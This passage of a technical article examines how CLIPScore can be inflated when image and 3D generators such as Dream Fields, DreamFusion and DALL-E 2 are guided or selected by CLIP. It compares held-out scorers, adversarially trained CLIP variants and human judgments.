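An adversarially trained CLIP can also be used to score images. Ganz and Elad compared CLIP-JEM with ordinary CLIP on a set of image-editing requests. They used both models to score edits made by Imagic, a good editing program, as well as the unedited originals and pure noise. They then changed each colour value by at most 2/255 to lower the scores of the edited pictures and raise those of the others.

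| Picture | CLIP | CLIP, after the attack | CLIP-JEM | CLIP-JEM, after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited as requested | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.202 | 0.195 |
| Unedited original | 0.274 | 0.355 | 0.181 | 0.187 |
| Noise | 0.203 | 0.304 | 0.091 | 0.096 |

After the attack, ordinary CLIP scored noise well above the correct edits. CLIP-JEM still ranked the images correctly, although its margin between edited and unedited pictures shrank from 0.021 to 0.009. Ganz and Elad also blended random noise into edited pictures. Ordinary CLIP gave the noisy versions higher scores, up to a noise share of about 45%, while CLIP-JEM's scores fell as the noise increased.

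Croce and colleagues looked at how scorers judge images made with other scorers. For each of 100 photographs, they started from a grey image and changed its pixels directly to find one with the same vector as the photograph. The table gives the average similarity between these images and the photographs. DINO is an image model trained without text.

| Model used for the search | Scored by ordinary CLIP | Scored by adversarially trained CLIP | Scored by DINO |
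|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Adversarially trained CLIP | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.43 |

People see noise in the first row of images and recognizable copies in the second. Ordinary CLIP scored the noise higher, while DINO and the adversarially trained CLIP ranked the images as people would. DINO's scores are the better evidence, because the adversarially trained CLIP was scoring images that it had been used to make.

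Adversarial training also brought CLIP closer to human judgment on unattacked images. In one test, people chose which of two images was more like a third. Ordinary CLIP matched their choices 87.2% of the time, and two adversarially trained versions matched them 90.6% and 92.3% of the time. The advantage disappeared after Croce and colleagues trained all the models further on such human choices, which brought each model to about 95%.

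This test compares images with other images. Neither group asked people whether an adversarially trained CLIP better measures how well a picture matches its prompt. Resistance to changes of 2/255 also doesn't guarantee resistance to CLIP guidance, which can change a picture without such a limit.

### Changing CLIP, the search or both

Ganz and Elad also tested CLIPAG in CLIPDraw, which draws with brush strokes, and varied the model and the search separately. They generated 100 prompts with ChatGPT and used two other CLIP models to measure R-precision, which is how often a model picks the correct prompt for a drawing from the full list.

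| Model guiding the drawing | Augmentation | Prompt identified by ViT-H/14 | Prompt identified by ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | No | 1% | 2% |
| CLIPAG | No | 32% | 19% |
| Ordinary CLIP | Yes | 70% | 31% |
| CLIPAG | Yes | 72% | 52% |

Retraining CLIP and adding augmentation to the search each helped a great deal on their own, so the fault lies partly in CLIP and partly in the search. Augmentation helped more than retraining according to both judging models' scores, and clearly more according to ViT-H/14's. Both judging models were trained on LAION images, as was the model that Ganz and Elad retrained, so the judging models' scores may be biased slightly towards CLIPAG.

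Croce and colleagues found the same pattern when they searched for pictures that match a prompt. A plain pixel search gave mostly noise with ordinary CLIP and recognizable subjects with the adversarially trained versions. When the search averaged over 32 augmented copies, ordinary CLIP gave recognizable pictures too, though with more fine noise. The best evidence that CLIP's gradients are poor is that retraining CLIP improved the pictures even though the search stayed the same. Direct Ascent Synthesis got coherent pictures from ordinary CLIP's gradients, which is the best evidence that the fault lies in the search.

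CLIPMasterPrints are a different kind of evidence that the fault lies in CLIP, because CLIP scores these images wrongly even when no search uses its gradients. The altered animal photographs don't favour either explanation, since they show only that an attack on one sentence often fails against a richer score.

The appearance of written words in the generated images seems to be due to a fault in what CLIP has learned. Words appeared even with CLIPAG's retrained encoder, and Fort and Whitaker had to suppress them with a negative prompt even though their search favours broad shapes over fine detail.

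## From Dream Fields to 2026: reporting CLIPScore for a generator that used CLIP

A team that generates images with CLIP needs another way to evaluate them. Researchers generating 3D objects from text met this problem early. No photograph shows what "a snail made of baguette" should look like from behind, so they could compare their results with little except the prompt, and CLIP was the obvious tool for that.

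### Dream Fields: scoring with a different model

Jain, Mildenhall and colleagues (2021) made 3D objects with CLIP guidance in *Zero-Shot Text-Guided Object Generation with Dream Fields*. A Dream Field is a neural network with about 280,000 parameters that assigns a colour and a density to every point in a cube. At each step, the program renders the object from a random direction, computes the CLIP similarity between that view and the prompt, and adjusts the network to raise that similarity. With this objective alone, the program produced half-transparent clouds near the camera that raised CLIP similarity but made no sense to people. The researchers therefore added random backgrounds, a boundary around the object and a reward for empty space.

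Dream Fields measured R-precision on 153 captions from MS-COCO photographs that show one main object. As precautions, it scored each object with a different model from the one that had guided it, and with the camera looking down from 45 degrees instead of the 30 degrees used during generation. For comparison, it also published the guiding model's scores, which are in brackets in the table. LiT is a Google model trained in the same way as CLIP on 3.6 billion other captioned images.

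| Model that guided the objects | R-precision with CLIP ViT-B/32 | R-precision with CLIP ViT-B/16 | R-precision with LiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (real photographs) | 77.1% | 79.1% | 75.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | (86.6%) | 74.2% | 42.8% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 59.8% | (93.5%) | 35.6% |
| LiT | 59.5% | 66.7% | (88.9%) |

Each model scored the objects it had guided about 10 to 14 points above real photographs, while the other two models scored them below photographs. Jain and colleagues concluded that the objects were overfit to the guiding model. The bracketed scores also use the new camera angle, so changing the angle was not enough to prevent overfitting.

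The scores also depended on which held-out model was used. Objects guided by ViT-B/16 scored 59.8% with OpenAI's other model, ViT-B/32, but only 35.6% with LiT, although all three models did about equally well on photographs. The two OpenAI models learned from the same pictures and may share errors that LiT doesn't make. LiT may also score crude renderings lower, and these figures can't separate the two explanations. The researchers looked at the objects themselves and found the LiT-guided ones the most detailed. Those guided by ViT-B/32 had the best held-out scores but looked too smooth and simple.

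The held-out models' scores agreed much better when used to compare versions of the same method. For objects generated with ViT-B/16 guidance, adding random backgrounds raised R-precision from 23.7% to 44.1% with ViT-B/32 and from 7.6% to 26.1% with LiT. Adding the boundary around the object raised it from 52.0% to 65.4% with ViT-B/32 and from 27.8% to 38.9% with LiT. A reader could therefore trust that the changes helped without knowing how well the objects matched their captions in absolute terms.

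A longer test on 79 other prompts shows the Goodhart effect within single runs. LiT guided the generation of the objects and ViT-B/32 scored them. The LiT score kept improving in runs up to ten times the usual length, but R-precision with ViT-B/32 fell after 5,000 to 10,000 steps. The long runs added striking detail, some of it unrealistic, including floating text that the researchers connected with typographic attacks. They stopped at 10,000 steps in most of their numerical comparisons. ViT-B/32 therefore helped select the published objects, but only very weakly, because all prompts shared one stopping point.

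### DreamFusion: the same test without colour

Nine months later, *DreamFusion* (Poole, Jain and colleagues, 2022) replaced CLIP with Imagen, Google's text-to-image diffusion model. The program renders a view, adds noise to it, and has Imagen predict the noise given the prompt. The difference between the predicted and actual noise gives the direction in which to change the object. The method uses no CLIP gradient, but Poole and colleagues still evaluated the results with CLIP R-precision, and noted that this gave an unfair advantage to Dream Fields and CLIP-Mesh, which was also guided by CLIP.

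All four researchers had worked on Dream Fields, and they also rebuilt it with DreamFusion's way of representing objects. The table lists scores for coloured views first, then for views of the shape without colour. Brackets again mark the guiding model.

| Objects and type of view | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs, colour | 77.1% | 79.1% | – |
| DreamFusion, colour | 75.1% | 77.5% | 79.7% |
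| Dream Fields as rebuilt, colour | 78.6% | (99.9%) | 82.9% |
| Dream Fields as published, colour | 68.3% | 74.2% | – |
| CLIP-Mesh, colour | 67.8% | 75.8% | 74.5% |
| DreamFusion, bare shape | 42.5% | 46.6% | 58.5% |
| Dream Fields as rebuilt, bare shape | 1.3% | (0.8%) | 1.4% |

Poole and colleagues write that DreamFusion outperformed both older systems on coloured views, which is true of the published versions. But the rebuilt Dream Fields scored higher than DreamFusion with both held-out models, and slightly higher than real photographs with ViT-B/32. A reader judging by the coloured views alone would have ranked its CLIP-guided objects first.

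Removing the colour reversed the ranking. The rebuilt Dream Fields fell almost to chance, while DreamFusion kept more than half of its score. In the Dream Fields objects, the subject had apparently been painted on a surface with hardly any matching shape. DreamFusion had an advantage in this test because it uses colourless views in some of its own steps. Even so, the result shows that two held-out CLIP models can both give a high score to an object that lacks the right three-dimensional shape. It doesn't prove that the coloured views were adversarial images, since a squirrel painted on a flat board is still recognizable.

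R-precision could mislead even without CLIP guidance. The simplest version of DreamFusion scored highest on plain surface colours, but its bulldog in a pirate hat had several heads. R-precision scores one view at a time, and a face on every side makes each view a better match for the prompt.

Several later papers on 3D generation also scored results with three CLIP models. In *TextMesh* (2023), CLIP-Mesh scored 99% to 100% with all three on 35 prompts, ahead of DreamFusion at 94.3% to 97.1% and the paper's own method at 91.4% to 94.3%. In the table above, DreamFusion is ahead of CLIP-Mesh. The different prompts may fully explain the reversal, but the camera angle also differed. *TextMesh* scored views from an elevation of 30 degrees, which CLIP-Mesh had used during generation, while the older CLIP-Mesh scores came from 45 degrees. *TextMesh* notes that R-precision doesn't measure realism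 or consistency between views, and adds a version of FID to cover them. That version compares the internal features of ViT-B/32, so it also depends on CLIP.

*Progressive Text-to-3D Generation for Automatic 3D Prototyping* (2023) scored depth maps as well as coloured views and asked 96 people to compare the results.

### DALL-E 2: generating from CLIP vectors

OpenAI's DALL-E 2 uses CLIP in a different way, described by Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*. One network, called the prior, takes a caption and produces a CLIP image vector. A diffusion model with GLIDE's architecture, called the decoder, then draws a picture from that vector and the caption. The prior is itself a diffusion model. It starts with a noisy vector $z^{(t)}$ and learns to recover the CLIP vector $z$ of the real picture that belongs to the caption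 $y$:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| f_\theta(z^{(t)}, t, y) - z \big\|^2$$

The prior is trained to predict the vector of a real picture, so training does not reward it for a higher CLIP similarity than real pictures have. After training, the program draws two vectors and keeps the one closer to the caption's text vector. If similarities are normally distributed, this selection raises the similarity by 0.56 standard deviations on average, compared with 3.04 for selecting the best of the original DALL-E's 512 candidates.

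An experiment with smaller models suggests why aiming for the highest similarity would have been a mistake. The researchers skipped the prior and gave the decoder the caption's text vector in place of an image vector. No vector can be more similar to the text, yet FID was 16.55, worse than the 7.99 they got with the prior. The decoder had trained only on the vectors of real images, which lie in a different region from text vectors.

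A CLIP vector also contains much more information than its similarity to one text. For a photograph of an apple with a note reading "iPod" on it, CLIP assigned a probability of 99.98% to the label "iPod" and 0.02% to "Granny Smith". But the decoder generated images of apples from that photograph's vector, and never an iPod.

Four of the DALL-E 2 paper's five authors had also worked on GLIDE, where the CLIP score and human raters had disagreed. The paper reports no CLIPScore for DALL-E 2's pictures. It relies mainly on human comparisons, and the stated reason is that FID does not always agree with human judgment.

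CLIP still had a part in the evaluation. Trying many generator settings on people would have been expensive, so Ramesh and colleagues trained a small model to predict what people would choose. It computes a weighted sum $f$ of the numbers in a picture's CLIP vector. The predicted probability that a person prefers picture $B$ to picture $A$ is

$$P(B \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(f(A) - f(B)\big)}$$

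OpenAI fitted a linear model on CLIP image embeddings to 15,000 comparisons from earlier human evaluations and used it to choose settings for both DALL-E 2 and GLIDE. Unlike CLIPScore, this model ignores the caption, and its weights are fitted to human preferences. It uses embeddings from a ViT-L/14, while those inside DALL-E 2 come from a larger ViT-H/16. Even if the tuning exploited some weakness of the smaller CLIP model, the final comparison would have been fair, because people judged the images.

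People preferred DALL-E 2's pictures to GLIDE's 48.9% of the time for photorealism, 45.3% for caption match and 70.5% for diversity, each with a margin of error of about 3 points. GLIDE was therefore slightly better at following captions, although DALL-E 2 was built around CLIP.

DALL-E 2 also confused colours more often than GLIDE, for example with "a red cube on top of a blue cube". The researchers suspect that CLIP's vector does not record which colour belongs to which object. If so, CLIPScore would be a particularly poor test of this failure, because the score depends on the same kind of vector.

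One of the paper's results does rely on CLIP alone. The researchers fitted another weighted sum to people's ratings of photographs, then used it instead of human judges to compare the beauty of the two systems' pictures for 512 artistic prompts.

### How closely a generator has been in contact with CLIP

What a published CLIPScore can show depends on how the generator used CLIP. The closest contact is a gradient from the scoring model itself, and papers still report such scores. Barber, Henry and Haile (2026), in *Generating Physically Sound Designs from Text and a Set of Physical Constraints*, present TIDES, a program that designs load-bearing structures such as a tower that looks like a stack of letters. It minimizes

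$$L = c + \beta_1 m - \beta_2 v$$

where $c$ is how far the structure gives way under a load, $m$ is a penalty for using too much or too little material and $v$ is the CLIP score. The paper also reports $v$ as the design's "visual performance".

A high $v$ is weak evidence that people would recognize the letters, but a low score means that the search failed, as with Big Sleep's collapsed pictures. Designs optimized only for stiffness did score low. The gap between designs made with and without the physical terms indicates how much optimizing for strength compromised the visual goal. Barber and colleagues had a far better check for the physical half of the problem, because they printed beams and bent them in a laboratory. Two of the text-guided designs flexed 13% and 19% more than the one designed for stiffness alone.

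*L-CLIPScore* (2025), a paper on image captioning, is stricter, stating that measures of this type cannot evaluate a captioning model trained with the same vectors because they will naturally score it highly. When the paper used its own score directly as a training target, captions tended to repeat words about a single object, much as CLIP-guided drawings repeated sailboats.

When the gradient guiding a generator comes from a model related to the scorer, CLIPScore is still useful for comparing versions of one method, as in the Dream Fields tests. Another example is *Alpha-CLIP* (2023), a version of CLIP that also takes a mask marking the part of the picture to attend to. The researchers used either Alpha-CLIP or the original ViT-B/16 to guide 3D objects and scored both sets with the original ViT-B/32. Alpha-CLIP's objects scored higher. Any similarity between guide and scorer should have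 favoured the original, so this result is more convincing than a higher score for the original would have been. CLIPScore would be a poor way to compare either method with one that doesn't use CLIP, as both GLIDE and the rebuilt Dream Fields illustrate.

Selection by CLIP is milder, but it makes comparisons depend on how much a generator's pictures vary. Suppose two generators have the same average CLIP similarity for a prompt, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.02. Keeping the best of 512 pictures raises the first generator's score by about 0.03 and the second's by about 0.06. The second then leads by 0.03, which is a large difference on this scale. Part of that lead may be real, since a more varied generator also produces more good pictures. Publishing the average before selection as well, or scoring the chosen pictures with another model, would help readers judge how much of the lead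 is real.

Some generators use CLIP only to encode the prompt. The first versions of Stable Diffusion use the text encoder of OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which is also the default scorer in Lightning AI's software. These generators do not optimize their images for a high CLIPScore, so the score can still reveal a missing object. It is less able to reveal errors that come from the text encoder. If the encoder barely distinguishes "a horse on an astronaut" from "an astronaut on a horse", the generator may draw the wrong one and the score may not change much. The overlap is only partial, because Stable Diffusion receives a vector for each token of the prompt and CLIPScore uses a single vector for the whole text.

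TikZero, a program that draws scientific figures, shows that sharing an encoder with the metric need not inflate a generator's score. Belouadi and colleagues built it around a SigLIP image encoder, trained it to imitate that encoder's output, and computed CLIPScore with SigLIP. It still scored below AutomaTikZ v2, which copies text and has no SigLIP encoder.

Training data is the weakest way CLIP can influence a generator. Many generators were trained on LAION's collections, which LAION filtered using CLIP. Even DreamFusion has this connection, because it uses Imagen, which was trained partly on LAION-400M. A generator trained on such pictures should learn to produce pictures that CLIP scores somewhat higher, including ones that contain words from their captions. This probably has little effect on whether CLIPScore can detect a missing object, but it is a reason to check the images for caption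 words before trusting a small lead in CLIPScore.

### What a held-out scorer can correct

A simple model shows what changing the scorer achieves. Suppose that the guiding model's score is the sum of the true match $X$, an error $C$ that it shares with the held-out scorer, and an error $E_1$ of its own. The held-out scorer has the same $X$ and $C$ but a different error $E_2$:

$$S_1 = X + C + E_1, \qquad S_2 = X + C + E_2$$

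If all the parts are independent and normally distributed, selecting pictures that raise $S_1$ by an amount $G$ is expected to have these effects:

$$\text{gain in } S_2 = G\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(C)}{\operatorname{Var}(S_1)}, \qquad \text{gain in } X = G\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(S_1)}$$

For example, let $X$ and $C$ each have a variance of 1 and $E_1$ a variance of 2. A gain of 4 points on the guiding model then comes with a gain of 2 points on the held-out scorer and 1 point of better match. Using the held-out scorer removes two of the three points of inflation, but its gain is still twice the real improvement. These numbers only illustrate the principle, because a gradient search can reach pictures that don't fit the assumptions behind them.

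Adding more scorers from the same family doesn't help with $C$. Two held-out OpenAI models both scored the rebuilt Dream Fields above DreamFusion, so averaging their scores would have given the same ranking. A scorer with different training data and a different design, such as the older retrieval model in the FuseDream comparison, should share fewer of their errors.

However, a scorer that is less similar to the generator's CLIP model can also be less accurate. That retrieval model did poorly even on real photographs, so some of the difference between two scorers is ordinary error. Jain and colleagues published the scores of real photographs beside those of generated pictures for all three of their models, which lets a reader see how well each scorer works on images that haven't been optimized.

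### Where CLIPScore agrees with people

CLIPScore takes very little time to compute. *L-CLIPScore* reports that the original CLIP scores 128 picture-caption pairs in 225 milliseconds. At that rate, the 30,000 pairs of a typical MS-COCO test take less than a minute. Anyone with the same pictures, prompts and version of CLIP will get the same result. Human ratings take far longer, and a second group of people may answer differently.

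The score also tends to rank systems sensibly when none of them followed a CLIP gradient and the differences between them are large. *UniDream* (2023) compared four systems that all draw on image diffusion models, using each to make 3D objects for 68 prompts. It scored four views of each object with ViT-B/32 and asked people which system's results they preferred.

| System | Share of people's choices | CLIP score | R-precision |
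|---|---|---|---|
| DreamFusion | 7.1% | 71.0 | 54.2% |
| Magic3D | 10.5% | 75.1 | 75.9% |
| MVDream | 32.1% | 75.7 | 76.8% |
| UniDream | 50.3% | 77.9 | 80.3% |

All three columns give the same order. If the CLIP score were unrelated to people's choices, that would happen once in 24 times, so agreement across four systems is modest evidence. The sizes of the differences don't match, since people chose MVDream three times as often as Magic3D but their CLIP scores differ by only 0.6. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Score Distillation Sampling Based Text-to-3D* (2024) also found that R-precision correlated well with human annotation for objects made with the help of diffusion models. These studies didn't test CLIP-guided objects, so their results are little evidence about them.

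*Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* (2024) grouped pictures by how well they actually matched their texts and found that CLIPScore performed poorly in the groups with good matches. High CLIPScores seemed to depend too much on prominent features that the picture got right. The paper introduces F-CLIPScore, a variant that responds more strongly to individual wrong words, but this performed poorly in the groups with bad matches. The paper therefore suggests first setting aside pictures with an extremely low CLIPScore, then using F-CLIPScore to look for finer errors in the rest.

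That would be a reasonable use of CLIPScore, but the need for it is shrinking. According to the same paper, recent generators rarely produce badly mismatched pictures, which fits the *GenAI-Bench* result for DALL-E 3.

CLIPScore can also miss a decline that is obvious to people. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested how image models handle subjects from different countries, editing each picture in five steps. The paper doesn't describe any optimization for CLIP, yet the average CLIP score rose slightly, from 3.0 to 3.2 on the paper's scale, while human quality ratings fell by 44.2%. The correlation between the two was 0.42, so CLIPScore accounted for about 18% of the variation in the ratings. Some disagreement is to be expected, because the ratings cover quality in general and not only the match with the text.

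### What papers report in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still publish CLIPScore for new generators, usually with some reservation and alongside other measures. *EMoE* (2025), a paper on estimating how uncertain a text-to-image model is, describes CLIPScore as widely used despite its known biases. It prefers CLIPScore to FID because CLIPScore measures the match with the prompt and needs fewer pictures. To guard against the biases, it adds ImageReward, a model trained to predict human preferences from a picture and its prompt, and a score for visual appeal that ignores the prompt. For prompts in Finnish, the appeal score was a respectable 5.9 out of 10, but ImageReward was a very low −2.1. The pictures were apparently pleasant but had little to do with the prompts, a mismatch that neither FID nor the appeal score could have revealed.

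*Shortcutting Pre-trained Flow Matching Diffusion Models is Almost Free Lunch* (2025), on making diffusion models faster, reports CLIP scores but doesn't compute them with OpenAI's CLIP models. Its researchers found that scores from those models often disagreed with human judgment, especially on poor synthetic pictures. For "A group of zebras grazing in the grass", OpenAI's models scored a picture with green land but no grass above another picture that people would prefer. Of the versions the researchers tried, only one from the company Jina ranked the two pictures as people would, so they used it for all their CLIP scores.

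Checking a scorer against human judgment before using it is good practice, but the paper illustrates its choice with a single pair of pictures. A team that compares several scorers on its own results could also easily, if unintentionally, choose one that overrates them. Choosing the scorer using pictures from other systems would be safer.

Belouadi and colleagues did the most to supplement CLIPScore with other evidence. They also measured how closely each figure resembles the original, how realistic the whole set looks, how similar the code is and how often a program has to start again after an error. They then recomputed CLIPScore with scrambled text and asked people to compare the figures. TikZero scored higher than AutomaTikZ v2 on the average of the automatic measures, 85.6 to 82.4, but lower on CLIPScore. In TIDES, by contrast, the score that guided the design is also the published measure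 of its appearance.

These papers are examples, so they can't show how common each practice is. The ones that avoided CLIP gradients also did the most to check the score.

Measures published beside CLIPScore are not always independent of it. Scores for visual appeal often come from small models that take CLIP vectors as input, like the one in the DALL-E 2 paper. Question-answering scores can also depend on CLIP, because some models that answer questions about pictures, such as LLaVA, use its image encoder. A team that guided its images with CLIP would need to check whether a second scorer also uses CLIP before treating its scores as independent evidence.
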